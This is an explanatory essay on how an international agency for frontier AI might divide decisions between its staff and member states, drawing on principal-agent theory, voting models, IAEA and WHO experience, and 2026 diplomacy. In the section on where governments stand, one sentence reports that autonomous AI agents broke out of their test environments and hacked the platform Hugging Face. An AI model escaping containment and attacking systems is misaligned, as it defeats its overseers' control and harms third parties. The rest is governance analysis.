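# How much an international AI agency's staff should decide, and how much its member states

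## What do an agency's staff decide, and what do its member states decide?

Governments create international agencies by treaty to do jobs that no single government can do, or that governments would not trust one another to do. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies the destruction of chemical arms and investigates reports of their use, and the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva coordinates the response to epidemics. Governments are now discussing an agency for the most advanced AI systems. Its designers will have to settle how much its permanent staff may decide on their own. The staff examine the evidence and usually know the subject better than diplomats, but governments answer to their citizens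 for the consequences.

Most agencies of this kind have the same three organs. All member states sit in a conference, which typically meets once a year and gives each state one vote. A smaller council of government representatives meets more often and takes most of the decisions between conferences. The IAEA's council, called the Board of Governors, has 35 members, the OPCW's has 41 and the WHO's has 34. A director-general heads the secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the organisation and not their home governments.

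Member states choose the council and the director-general, and the director-general hires the staff. The conference elects most or all of the council, although at the IAEA the outgoing board fills some seats itself, which the agency's Statute reserves for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI agency on that model would presumably keep seats for the United States and China. The IAEA's board appoints the director-general for four years with the conference's approval, while at the OPCW and the WHO the conference appoints the director-general on the council's recommendation. The founding treaties forbid the staff to take instructions from any government. This arrangement is awkward because a director-general who wants a second term needs the votes of governments whose conduct the staff may be examining.

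### One data centre, five decisions

Calls for a "strong" or "independent" secretariat are common but can mean very different things. An agency exercises judgment at five steps: it sets the rule, gathers information, makes a technical finding, determines compliance, and chooses the response. An invented case shows how much depends on which of these steps are left to staff.

Suppose a treaty requires its members to declare every AI training run whose training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used) exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellite images and electricity records then suggest that a large data centre in one member state has run close to full power for sixty days, but that state's government has declared nothing.

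Somebody has to set the rule and decide what it covers. For example, developers often use one model to generate the text on which they train the next, and the rule has to specify whether that work counts towards the 10²⁶ limit. It also has to specify whether training that pauses and resumes a month later is one run or two. A secretariat with power at this step could settle such questions itself, or lower the limit as training methods improve. It would in effect be legislating, and a government could find itself under a stricter obligation than the one it had accepted.

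The staff may also have more or less power to gather facts. If they have little, they write to the host government and wait for whatever reply it chooses to send. If they have a great deal, the director-general can send inspectors at short notice without asking the council, and the host has to let them in. The host then risks losing secrecy, because inspectors who can read the machines' logs might also see customers' data, military work, or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. But an inspection doesn't in itself establish that a state has broken the rules, and a state with nothing to hide may benefit from one.

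The technical finding in this case is a piece of arithmetic with a soft spot in it. Say the inspectors count 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a training run do not sustain their peak speed, and the inspectors estimate that these averaged 40% of it. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

That total is just over the limit. If the chips averaged 30%, it drops to 7.8 × 10²⁵ and the operator had nothing to declare. The operator may also say that half the machines were answering customers' queries, which is not training. Somebody has to choose between these estimates and say how confident they are. Giving the secretariat more power at this step means that its staff make that choice and publish it, and that no council can edit or withhold the report. The staff could not punish anyone with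 the report, but once it is public, ambassadors will find it awkward to ignore when they vote.

Everyone might accept the figure of 1.04 × 10²⁶ and still disagree about whether the state broke its obligations. Its ambassador could argue that a private company hid the run from the government, that the declaration was late rather than missing, or that a 4% excess is well within the margin of error. Knowledge of chips does not settle these arguments about law and fault. If the secretariat decides whether states have complied, it could formally declare a government in breach. If the council decides, the state's allies, trading partners and rivals all vote on the question.

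The last decision is how to respond. The agency could accept a late declaration and an apology. It could also demand that the run stop, suspend the host's voting rights, ask members to stop selling it chips, or take the matter to the UN Security Council. Staff have no customs officers or soldiers, so most of these measures work only if governments carry them out. The plausible power for staff here is a temporary one, with the director-general able to order a pause in the run until the council can meet. That could matter a good deal if the developer was days from finishing the model, but it could do expensive damage if the 40% figure was wrong.

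A government can therefore consistently want a powerful secretariat at one step and a weak one at the next. A government with valuable secrets and many friends on the council might fear inspectors far more than verdicts, while a small state with few friends might fear verdicts more. The steps also depend on one another. A council with full legal power to order a shutdown can do little if it learns only what the host chooses to declare. Staff who control the wording of a finding have some influence over the determination, even without a vote.

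### Delegation and pooling

Political scientists distinguish two ways a state can give up control over a decision. In delegation, states hand the decision to officials. In pooling, governments still make the decision together, but each gives up its veto and accepts the result of a vote.

In the compliance example, suppose the council has 30 members, including the host of the data centre. If the council decides by unanimity, the host can block any determination against itself. If it decides by two-thirds of all members, a determination needs 20 votes, so the host must find ten other governments to join it in voting against. The host loses much of its control, but no official gains power, because the states have pooled the decision rather than delegated it. If the treaty instead lets the director-general make the determination, the states have delegated it. How much they have delegated depends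 on whether the council can overturn the result, and how many votes that takes.

Delegating and pooling also carry different risks. A government that delegates authority to staff risks officials doing something no member wanted, while one that pools authority with other members risks being outvoted. Better supervision of the staff doesn't reduce the risk of being outvoted, and a veto in the council doesn't protect against a director-general who can act without the council.

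### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have not yet created an AI agency with such powers, but they began to discuss one more seriously after a series of incidents over the summer. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the worst of these, in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

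On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. "Frontier" models are the most capable at any given time. The leaders who signed the appeal want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

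The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were among those missing. The latest available total is 32 states and the Commission, which the news aggregator HeadTopics attributes to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

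The proposed institution has some odd gaps when compared with the five steps. Setting standards is a form of rule-making, but the signatories do not say whether staff or states would do it, or whether the standards would be binding. To "enable" verification might mean sending inspectors or lending equipment to national ones. Convening states leaves the response to governments. The signatories do not mention the compliance determination.

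The signatories also do not say who would decide that a model has crossed a threshold, which may be the most consequential omission. They do not specify the thresholds either, as the Hindustan Times pointed out. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help. Evaluators cannot measure this directly, so they have to design tests, run them, and judge whether a model that failed would have passed with better tools or more attempts. The decision could be made by the company that built the model, a national testing institute, the agency's staff, a vote of the council, or a scientific panel like the UN's, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. If it required a vote, governments would have to agree that there is a problem before they could be called together to discuss it. Researchers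 outside government have drafted treaties that assign such powers, but the 32 states have not endorsed any of them in this text.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered a different group in Paris on 9 November. The resulting document is called the Paris Call in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Paris Declaration in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine states signed it that day, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, three of the states absent in September. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers also commit to including ways to shut their models down.

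The Paris text is more cautious about institutions than the September one. Under it, "competent national authorities" establish or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance. The signatories set no thresholds and name nobody to judge whether a model has crossed one. As for an international body, they speak only of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks a means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and the wording supports that complaint. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market, which would provide some enforcement if governments adopted the idea. By his count, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government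 and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November.

He gave that count in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the summit to ask member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He wants independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the outcome as a political appeal, not an agreement. None of these press accounts names the body that would provide this oversight.

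Gill had set expectations low beforehand, telling the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the framework would not be uniform global regulation and that countries would make different choices within it. He hoped they would share comparable evaluations, common terminology and information about incidents and near misses. This would help with two of the five steps, gathering information and making findings, and leave the other three to national governments. Three meetings in 2027 could develop the idea further: a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May, a summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.

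The United States opposes global governance of AI. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Taken at face value, that rules out both pooling decisions among states and delegating them to an agency's staff. The US treasury secretary still took part in the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States was not among the states that signed there that day.

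China has no such objection to intergovernmental bodies, and in July it founded one. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed the agreement setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin, presents WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. WAICO does not look like an inspectorate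 so far. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives its aims as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no power to verify anything.

China did not sign in Paris either, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence after Bridgetown that either government had made a commitment. The two have made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Most of the laboratories that build frontier models are in these two countries. If either country stayed out, an agency could still write standards and examine data centres elsewhere, but its inspectors would have no right to enter many of the sites that worry governments most.

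## Why would states hand judgment to officials they do not fully control?

Political scientists usually approach this question through principal-agent theory, which economists use to study problems such as how owners control managers. A principal gives an agent a task to carry out. In an international agency, the member states are the principal and the secretariat is the agent. *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community* (Pollack, 1997) applied the theory to what is now the European Union, and *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) extended it to international organisations in general.

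Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke, so the power to dismiss someone is not enough to make a principal. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but it becomes the president's principal only when it lends him some of its own revocable authority, such as the power to write environmental regulations. The members of an AI agency would qualify as principals, although taking authority back from the staff might mean amending a treaty. In the EU, a treaty amendment needs the agreement of every government and ratification by every country. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, calls treaty amendment the "nuclear option" because it is so effective and so hard to use.

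Agency slack is anything an agent does on its own that its principals did not want. It is called shirking when inspectors avoid a difficult site to save themselves trouble, and slippage when officials read a 10²⁶ FLOP limit more strictly than governments meant it because they wanted a lower one. Governments can reduce slack by screening candidates and monitoring their work, but this takes money and attention, which Hawkins and colleagues count as a cost of delegation even when the staff turn out to be loyal.

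Staff can also have wide formal discretion but little freedom in practice. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But Hawkins and colleagues judge that the inspectors had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

Principals have four main reasons to accept these costs, according to Pollack. An agent can check whether each member is keeping its promises and tell the others. It can fill in details of a treaty that negotiators could not have spelled out in advance. It can write regulations that are too complex for governments to debate line by line, or that need an author with no reason to favour one country's firms. It can also control which proposals come to a vote, so that the losers of the last vote do not keep reopening the question. These reasons fit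 the powers that EU governments gave the European Commission and the Court of Justice, but not those of the European Parliament, which in Pollack's view gained its powers because governments cared about democratic legitimacy.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote widely on regulation, identified two main reasons why governments delegate. They delegate for efficiency when officials know more or can work faster than they can. They delegate for credibility when nobody would believe their promises if they kept control over carrying them out. These two reasons call for different kinds of staff.

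### When is a biased expert worth trusting?

A simple model shows what the council gains from expert staff and how much bias it should accept in return. Every possible response to the undeclared training run lies on a scale from −1 (doing nothing) to +1 (stopping the run at once). One point on the scale is the right response, but which one depends on facts the council does not have. The council's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the right one, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

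The council's uncertainty has variance V. If the council decides without help, its best choice is the average of the possibilities, and its expected loss is V.

The staff investigate and arrive at an estimate of the right response. Their estimate has an error, e, which averages zero and has variance R. They also have a bias, b. People who choose to work on AI safety may be more cautious than ministers, for example, so they pick a response that is stricter than their own estimate by b. In total they miss by b + e, and the square of that is b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages out to zero, which leaves an expected loss of b² + R. The council therefore does better by delegating when

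b² + R < V

Suppose the council thinks the right response is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The variance of a uniform distribution is the square of its width divided by 12, so V = 2²/12 = 1/3. Perfectly informed staff have R = 0, and the council should trust them as long as their bias is below √(1/3), or about 0.58, which is more than a quarter of the width of the scale. If the staff's evidence is poor and R is 1/4, the tolerable bias falls to √(1/12), or about 0.29. In the data-centre case, R would be high if the inspectors could not tell whether the chips had averaged 30% or 40% of their peak speed.

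Instead of delegating the decision, the council could ask the staff for their estimate and then decide for itself. This would be the best arrangement if the staff were honest, since the council would lose only R, but biased staff have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose they know the right response exactly and have a bias of 0.3. If the council took their number at face value, they would report 0.3 too much. The council would learn to subtract 0.3, the staff would add more to compensate, and soon the council could learn nothing from precise numbers.

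The staff can still send rough messages that the council will believe. At a bias of 0.3, the most they can credibly convey is whether the right response lies below or above −0.6. The council chooses −0.8 if told "below" and +0.2 if told "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. Staff who find that the right response is exactly −0.6 would like the council to choose −0.3, which is equally far from both choices, so they gain nothing by lying. The council's expected loss is about 0.17, compared with 0.09, the square of the bias, if it had let the staff decide.

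That result depends on the council being unable to check what the staff tell it. If inspectors can hand over machine logs and chip counts, and governments' own experts can redo the calculations, the council gets the information without the staff's bias and has less reason to hand them the decision. Secrecy makes this harder, because the host of a data centre might let a few inspectors read its logs only if they never show them to the other members.

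Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, doubted that expertise alone could explain delegation, pointing out that elected politicians design very detailed tax policies and parliamentary committees routinely hire consultants. In the model's terms, a government can lower its own V by employing experts. The United States already has specialists who could assess a training run, while a small state may have none, so the small state has more to gain from a knowledgeable secretariat. But experts who work for one government may not convince the others, so a council of thirty well-informed governments could still lack an account of the facts that all of them accept.

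### A promise that others will believe

Majone's second logic starts from the fact that governments go back on promises that become inconvenient. An electricity company can't move a power station once it is built, so politicians are then tempted to win votes by forcing its prices below cost, and a company that expects this will not build. Nearly thirty American states set up commissions to regulate utilities between 1907 and 1922. Majone reports that some economic historians think the purpose was to stop city governments from imposing rules that would scare off investment.

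The problem is worse between countries because each government also has to convince the others. Majone gives the example of an agreement on heavy fines for industrial polluters. If each country enforces the agreement itself, its regulators will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and foreigners will find it hard to tell leniency from reasonable judgment. A supranational body such as the European Commission has less reason to protect any one country's firms. Majone grants that its capacity to monitor firms is limited, but thinks monitoring under an agreement between governments would be worse.

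An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. Two rival states might each be willing to hold back a large training run, but only if each expected the agency to catch the other breaking the treaty and act on the violation. Both know that a council of governments will include the offender's friends, and that by then the offender will have money, jobs and perhaps a military advantage at stake.

Officials who agree with the council would not help governments keep their original promise, as a variation on the model shows. Suppose the right response is the one governments wanted when they signed the treaty. Years later, a case involves an ally's company, and the council now wants a response that is 0.5 more lenient. Even with perfect information, the council would lose 0.5², or 0.25, measured against the original response. Perfectly informed staff with a bias of 0.3 towards strictness would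 lose only 0.09, so they would keep the promise better than the council would. But the sitting council would rather decide for itself, because the staff disagree with it by 0.8, well past the limit of 0.58.

Majone argued in 2001 that a government that wants credibility should choose an agent whose values "visibly and systematically" differ from its own, and then refrain from meddling (summarised in Alter, *Agents or Trustees?*, 2008). On his account, an agent that had to follow the politician's directions "could not possibly enhance the commitment". The difference has to be visible because the government needs to convince outsiders. A state deciding whether to pause its own training run will want to know who can hire and dismiss the agency's director-general.

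So a council that wants expertise should choose like-minded staff and supervise them, while one that wants credibility should appoint people it expects to disagree with and leave them alone. Governments do not seem to follow the second part of this advice closely. Franchino (2002) classified 601 provisions of EU legislation by whether the reason for delegating to the Commission was efficiency or credibility. To his surprise, legal constraints on the Commission were generally more common where the reason was credibility. Only constraints that helped national officials keep control were more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency. Perhaps governments that wanted credibility still insisted on safeguards, but chose ones that did not give control back to their own officials.

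States have reason to be careful, because authority that makes a promise credible is by design hard to take back. Majone adds that elected politicians can transfer their powers to officials but not their legitimacy, and he thinks this loss is sometimes the largest drawback of delegating. Alter (2008), writing about courts, distinguishes delegation that binds others from delegation that binds the government itself, and finds that the first kind is more common and less of a threat to sovereignty. For a country without frontier laboratories, an AI inspectorate would mostly bind others. The United States and China would mainly be binding themselves, which may be one reason other countries are more enthusiastic about an agency.

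### How a divided council gives staff more room

A real council has dozens of views, not the single one assumed so far, and its divisions can protect staff from correction. Punishing or overruling an agent usually takes a vote, so Pollack argues that the agent can depart far from what most members want as long as it doesn't provoke enough of them to form the required majority.

Suppose a council has three members, who want strictness levels of 0, 4 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own position. The staff choose a number, and the council may replace it with any other if enough members agree.

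If three member states' preferences range from 0 to 10 and overruling the staff takes a unanimous vote, any staff choice within that range stands. Suppose the staff choose 7. Any lower number is worse for the member at 10, and any higher number is worse for the member at 0, so one of them would block any change. All three would vote to overrule the staff only if the choice fell outside the range, at 12 for example.

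If two votes are enough to replace the staff's choice, the staff lose nearly all of this freedom. When they choose 7, the members at 0 and 4 vote to replace it with 4. When they choose 2, the members at 4 and 10 do the same. Only 4 can't be replaced, because any move away from it makes two of the three members worse off. The change in voting rule shrinks the staff's range from the whole scale to a single point, even though the members' opinions stay the same.

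What replaces a decision the council rejects also matters. Suppose two votes can cancel the staff's choice, but the result then returns to 0 and the council can't substitute its own number. The member at 4 would rather have 7 than 0, since 7 is three steps away and 0 is four. The member at 10 agrees, so a choice of 7 now stands. The staff can go as high as 8 before the member at 4 would rather cancel.

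Disagreement among member states gives staff more freedom only if staff can act without prior approval. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, combine two questions: whether staff need members' approval before they act, and how many members must agree to approve or overturn an action. Staff who don't need approval have the most freedom when many members must agree to overturn their actions. The same voting rule gives staff who do need approval the least freedom, because just as many members must agree before they can act. In the example, if the agency's current practice is 4 and any change needs unanimous approval, the staff cannot change it.

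Governments can foresee this when they negotiate. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less as their preferences diverge, even when the potential benefits are the same. So the disagreements that would make a strong secretariat hard to control may also lead states to refuse to create one. The United States and China probably disagree about AI more than most pairs of founding members of an international agency have disagreed about its subject.

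Evidence for the voting mechanism is suggestive at best. Alter, in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*, reports an argument by George Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett that fits the three-member example. They hold that the European Court of Justice has more freedom when it interprets treaties, which governments can change only by unanimity, than when it interprets ordinary EU laws, which they can change with fewer votes. But other scholars used the same theory to argue that the court must be obedient because its judges serve short terms. Alter objects that almost any behaviour can be taken to confirm the theory. Officials who do what governments want may fear punishment, or they may simply agree with the governments.

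### Do staff behave like agents at all?

Principal-agent models take the staff's preferences as given, and many assume that officials want bigger budgets and more power. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore object that this leaves out what bureaucracies are like from the inside. They build on the sociologist Max Weber, who traced officials' power to their expert knowledge and to rules that appear impersonal, and argue that international staff have authority of their own, beyond what member states delegate to them. Their *Rules for the World* (2004) adds that international organisations can become obsessed with their own rules.

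Both points expose gaps in the model. The formula assumes that the council and the staff are answering the same question, but officials often help frame it. If an AI agency's staff decided that generating text for a later model did not count as training, some large projects would never reach the council. The formula also assumes that the council knows how large R is. Staff devoted to their procedures might apply a test designed for last year's models to a new kind of system and report the result as confidently as before. The council would then trust them too much, even if their bias were zero.

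Cortell and Peterson use this approach to explain where bias comes from, and trace it largely to professional training, which gives officials a shared sense of the right way to act. The WHO's staff, for instance, are mostly doctors and public-health experts. Such training does not always make officials push for more power. In 1983 the director-general, Halfdan Mahler, warned member states not to draw the organisation into political disputes beyond its constitution. An official who cared only about expanding his agency would have had little reason to say that. Cortell and Peterson's account suggests that an AI agency's b would depend heavily on recruitment, since former safety researchers, laboratory engineers and diplomats would bring different habits of judgment.

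Alter goes further and argues that some officials are trustees rather than agents in the usual sense. States choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation and ask them to use their best judgment on behalf of a third party. Her main example is international judges. Threats to cut a budget or refuse a second term work poorly on people who care more about their professional standing, so governments try to persuade them or publicly discredit their reasoning. In the three-member example, two members with enough votes to overrule a trustee might still hold back, because overruling the trustee would make them look as if they were hiding something.

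Trusteeship fits Majone's credibility logic well, but it suits a secretariat less than a court, partly because of how states appoint people. In her chapter on the limits of states' power over courts, Alter cites Erik Voeten's count of 5,010 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, in which a state's own judge probably saved it from an adverse ruling only eleven times. One judge among many can rarely change a result. A secretariat has a single director-general, so governments that influence that appointment, or the director-general's hopes of a second term, may influence everything the staff publish. The inspectors in Iraq had professional reputations too, but still faced the pressure that Hawkins and colleagues describe.

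Stewardship theory holds that some officials need little control because they already want what the member states want. Jankauskas's *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* compared two UN bodies using interviews and documents. It found that the Food and Agriculture Organization behaved like an agent in the usual sense, while at the World Food Programme member states trusted the staff and supervised them more informally. Two cases can show that both patterns exist, but not how common either is.

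The model can accommodate stewards if it includes the burden of supervision. Suppose perfectly informed staff have a bias of 0.5, and supervision would reduce it to 0.2 but impose a loss of 0.1 on the council. The council loses 0.25 without supervision and 0.04 + 0.1, or 0.14, with it, so supervising is worthwhile. If the bias is only 0.2 from the start, the council loses just 0.04 without supervision, which is less than the 0.1 it would lose by supervising. But the council can't observe the bias directly and has to infer it from years of the staff's decisions, which a new agency would not have.

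Jankauskas expects stewardship where members and staff have similar goals and neither side knows much more than the other. Staff who help governments develop common tests for AI models might come close to meeting these conditions. Inspectors at an undeclared data centre would not, because their findings would help some members and hurt others, and most council members could not check them.

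## Do independent secretariats perform better, or escape control?

Evidence from existing organisations gives some support to both views. Governments give better ratings to agencies whose staff are independent in practice. But they have cut the budgets or tightened the supervision of most UN bodies whose staff control their own hiring. Nearly all of this evidence comes from agencies that deliver aid, set standards or provide public services, and an agency that inspected rival powers would work under different conditions.

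### How much authority states have handed over

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, measured the formal authority of 72 organisations as it stood in 2010. For delegation, they checked whether the secretariat could take the initiative in nine kinds of business, such as drafting the budget or proposing that a member be suspended. For pooling, they looked at how governments take final decisions in six areas, and gave the highest scores to organisations where a simple majority could bind every member without each state ratifying the decision.

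The two scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, governments decide by simple majority, but the staff of 300 do little more than support their committees. In the Andean Community, a bloc of South American countries, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to the Andean Court, though governments keep their vetoes.

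Organisations with more members tend to have more delegation and more pooling. Those that cover many policy areas have more delegation but less pooling. Hooghe and Marks reason that governments need staff to manage the complexity of a broad agenda, but keep their vetoes when an organisation could affect many sensitive domestic issues. Delegation is lower where one member is far more powerful than the average member.

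An AI agency with a worldwide membership and a single task would resemble the organisations that decide by majority. It is harder to predict how much its members would delegate to its staff, because a large membership points to more delegation, while a narrow task and very unequal members point to less. The effect of unequal power is also uncertain, since it loses statistical significance when Hooghe and Marks use conditions at each organisation's founding, the stage an AI agency would be at. Their model explains about two-thirds of the variation in pooling but only a quarter of the variation in delegation.

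They also found no evidence for Hawkins and colleagues' expectation that states delegate less when their preferences diverge. But they had to infer those preferences from UN votes, and they think a valid test will need better data.

None of the 72 secretariats makes the final decision on policy, the budget, appointments, or the admission or suspension of members. An AI secretariat that could suspend a state on its own would have a power none of them has. None of the nine kinds of business used to score delegation is specific to inspections or technical findings, so a secretariat with very intrusive inspectors could still get a low score.

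### Independence on paper and in practice

Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, suspected that member states were the main obstacle to good performance. He argues that governments set up an agency to serve a shared goal but later press it to serve their national interests, much like the governments in Majone's account that break inconvenient promises. Officials have less reason to harm the agency, since good results help them win money and influence. Many scholars who worry about agency slack instead expect tightly controlled organisations to perform best.

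To test this, Lall collected ratings of 53 organisations by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments, which mostly judged results, cost control and openness. He then scored each organisation's independence on six points:

- whether staff propose policies
- whether staff draft the budget
- whether staff prepare the governing body's agenda
- whether the governing body decides by majority
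- how much of its funding comes from donors other than states
- how much income it earns itself

He did this twice, once from the formal rules and once from a survey of the organisations' heads and their financial statements.

Scores for independence on paper and in practice often differ (their correlation is 0.35), and only independence in practice predicts performance. Each extra point out of six for independence in practice is associated with an average performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the organisation's age, staff numbers and field offices. The equivalent figure for independence on paper is 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) also concludes that states' pursuit of narrow political interests is the most serious threat to performance.

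Formal powers also seem to have mattered less than resources during the pandemic. *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* found that organisations with larger staffs were more likely to expand their activities, though expansion does not necessarily mean good performance. Formal power to set the agenda did not significantly strengthen the effect of staff size in the main test, although it did in an alternative version.

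Lall's five sets of outsiders' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance, but they agree moderately well with one another and with surveys that include developing countries, so they don't simply reflect one government's prejudices. It is harder to tell whether independence improves performance. Governments may leave an agency alone because it is doing well, and a comparison at one point in time can't by itself show that independence came first.

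States may also give up control mainly where success is easy. Hooghe and Marks describe OTIF, which coordinates standards for international rail traffic. Its member governments accept majority votes even though there are fairly few of them. Every railway loses if the standards don't match, and no government risks much by being outvoted. If most independent agencies had such easy tasks, they would look effective whether or not independence helped them.

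Lall's index also mixes different kinds of independence. It counts majority voting in the governing body, which is a form of pooling. Majority voting protects the agency from a single government's veto but gives staff no new power. Two of the index's six points concern money. Because Lall adds all six together, his main results cannot show whether an agency benefits more from freer staff, majority voting or having its own income.

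### When governments punish their staff

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, studied when staff escape control, which they call slack. They used reports by the UN's own inspection unit to study sixteen UN bodies, one of them at two dates. Slack is hard to observe, so they inferred it from how member states reacted. The four signs were hiring someone to evaluate the agency, setting up a committee to monitor it, cutting its budget, and cutting its staff. An agency with three or more of these signs scored 1, and an agency with none scored 0.

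They found that slack reliably occurred under two combinations of conditions, both of which included staff control over hiring. In one, outside groups also had wide access to the organisation. In the other, the organisation's mandate was vague and its departments had considerable authority of their own.

In their data, the staffing rules favoured the secretariat in eleven of the seventeen cases, and ten of those eleven showed substantial slack. Only one of the other six did. The World Tourism Organization, which they studied twice, moved from the first group to the second, and its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3. This doesn't prove that the staffing rules caused the difference in slack, since governments unhappy with the staff may have tightened the rules for that reason.

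The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was the exception among the eleven. Its managers controlled hiring, but Heldt and colleagues suggest that short contracts and high turnover kept the staff from developing strong aims of their own. *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* reports that the EU, the International Monetary Fund, the WHO and UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency) have also recruited without states' explicit approval since their creation.

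Of the sixteen bodies, the IAEA is the closest to an AI inspectorate and the only one with none of the four conditions. Its director-general tightly controlled its departments, its mandate was precise, outsiders had limited access, and the staffing rules favoured the member states. The only sign of slack was a budget cut.

Inferring slack from punishment works reasonably well when members broadly agree. In 1993, for example, the UN's inspectors reported that the WHO was falling short in its work on local health systems. Member states froze its regular budget, and major donors cut their funding. But a divided council may be unable to punish an agency, as the three-member example showed. The agencies with the most freedom to depart from their members' wishes could then get the lowest slack scores.

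The opposite error is also possible, because one powerful member may punish an agency for a decision that others supported. After UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, with the backing of Russia and of African and Arab states, the United States withheld its contributions and eventually left. Heldt and colleagues give this as an example of slack because the US government blamed the secretariat for pushing the decision. But it was at least partly pooling, because other members had outvoted the United States.

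A similar problem would arise if inspectors reported a violation by a major power and that power stopped paying. The staff would have done what the treaty required, but the budget cut would count as evidence against them. Cortell and Peterson (2021), in *Autonomy and international organisations*, deal with this by separating independence that member states intended from behaviour they did not intend. They start from the delegation contract, the agreement in which states set out what they expect of the staff, and study the WHO and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Two organisations are too few to show how often staff do things that states never intended. Secretariats can also lose influence. Elsig (2010), in *Principal–agent theory and the World Trade Organisation*, found that the WTO staff's influence over trade negotiations had declined.

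### Officials who design new agencies

Staff can gain influence before their agency exists. Johnson (2014) reports that officials from existing organisations helped design about two-thirds of today's intergovernmental organisations. The World Food Programme, for example, grew out of a proposal that FAO officials revived after fourteen years.

States sometimes rely on officials who openly oppose them. In the early 1990s the WHO and five other agencies each ran their own AIDS programme, and the WHO raised $37 million for its programme in one year. Donor governments grew tired of the duplication and in 1993 demanded one new organisation. The six agencies condemned the idea and vowed to stop it, yet the donors asked the agencies' officials to design the new body, UNAIDS. The officials gave their own agencies permanent seats on its board and gave civil society groups five seats.

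Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, explain this with a principal-agent model. States that design an organisation alone may get it wrong because they lack experience of running one. Officials have that experience but can hold back their effort, and have reason to if the new body might take over their work. Giving them a freer hand in the design rewards their effort. So when states badly need expertise, they may grant wide discretion even to officials who disagree with them.

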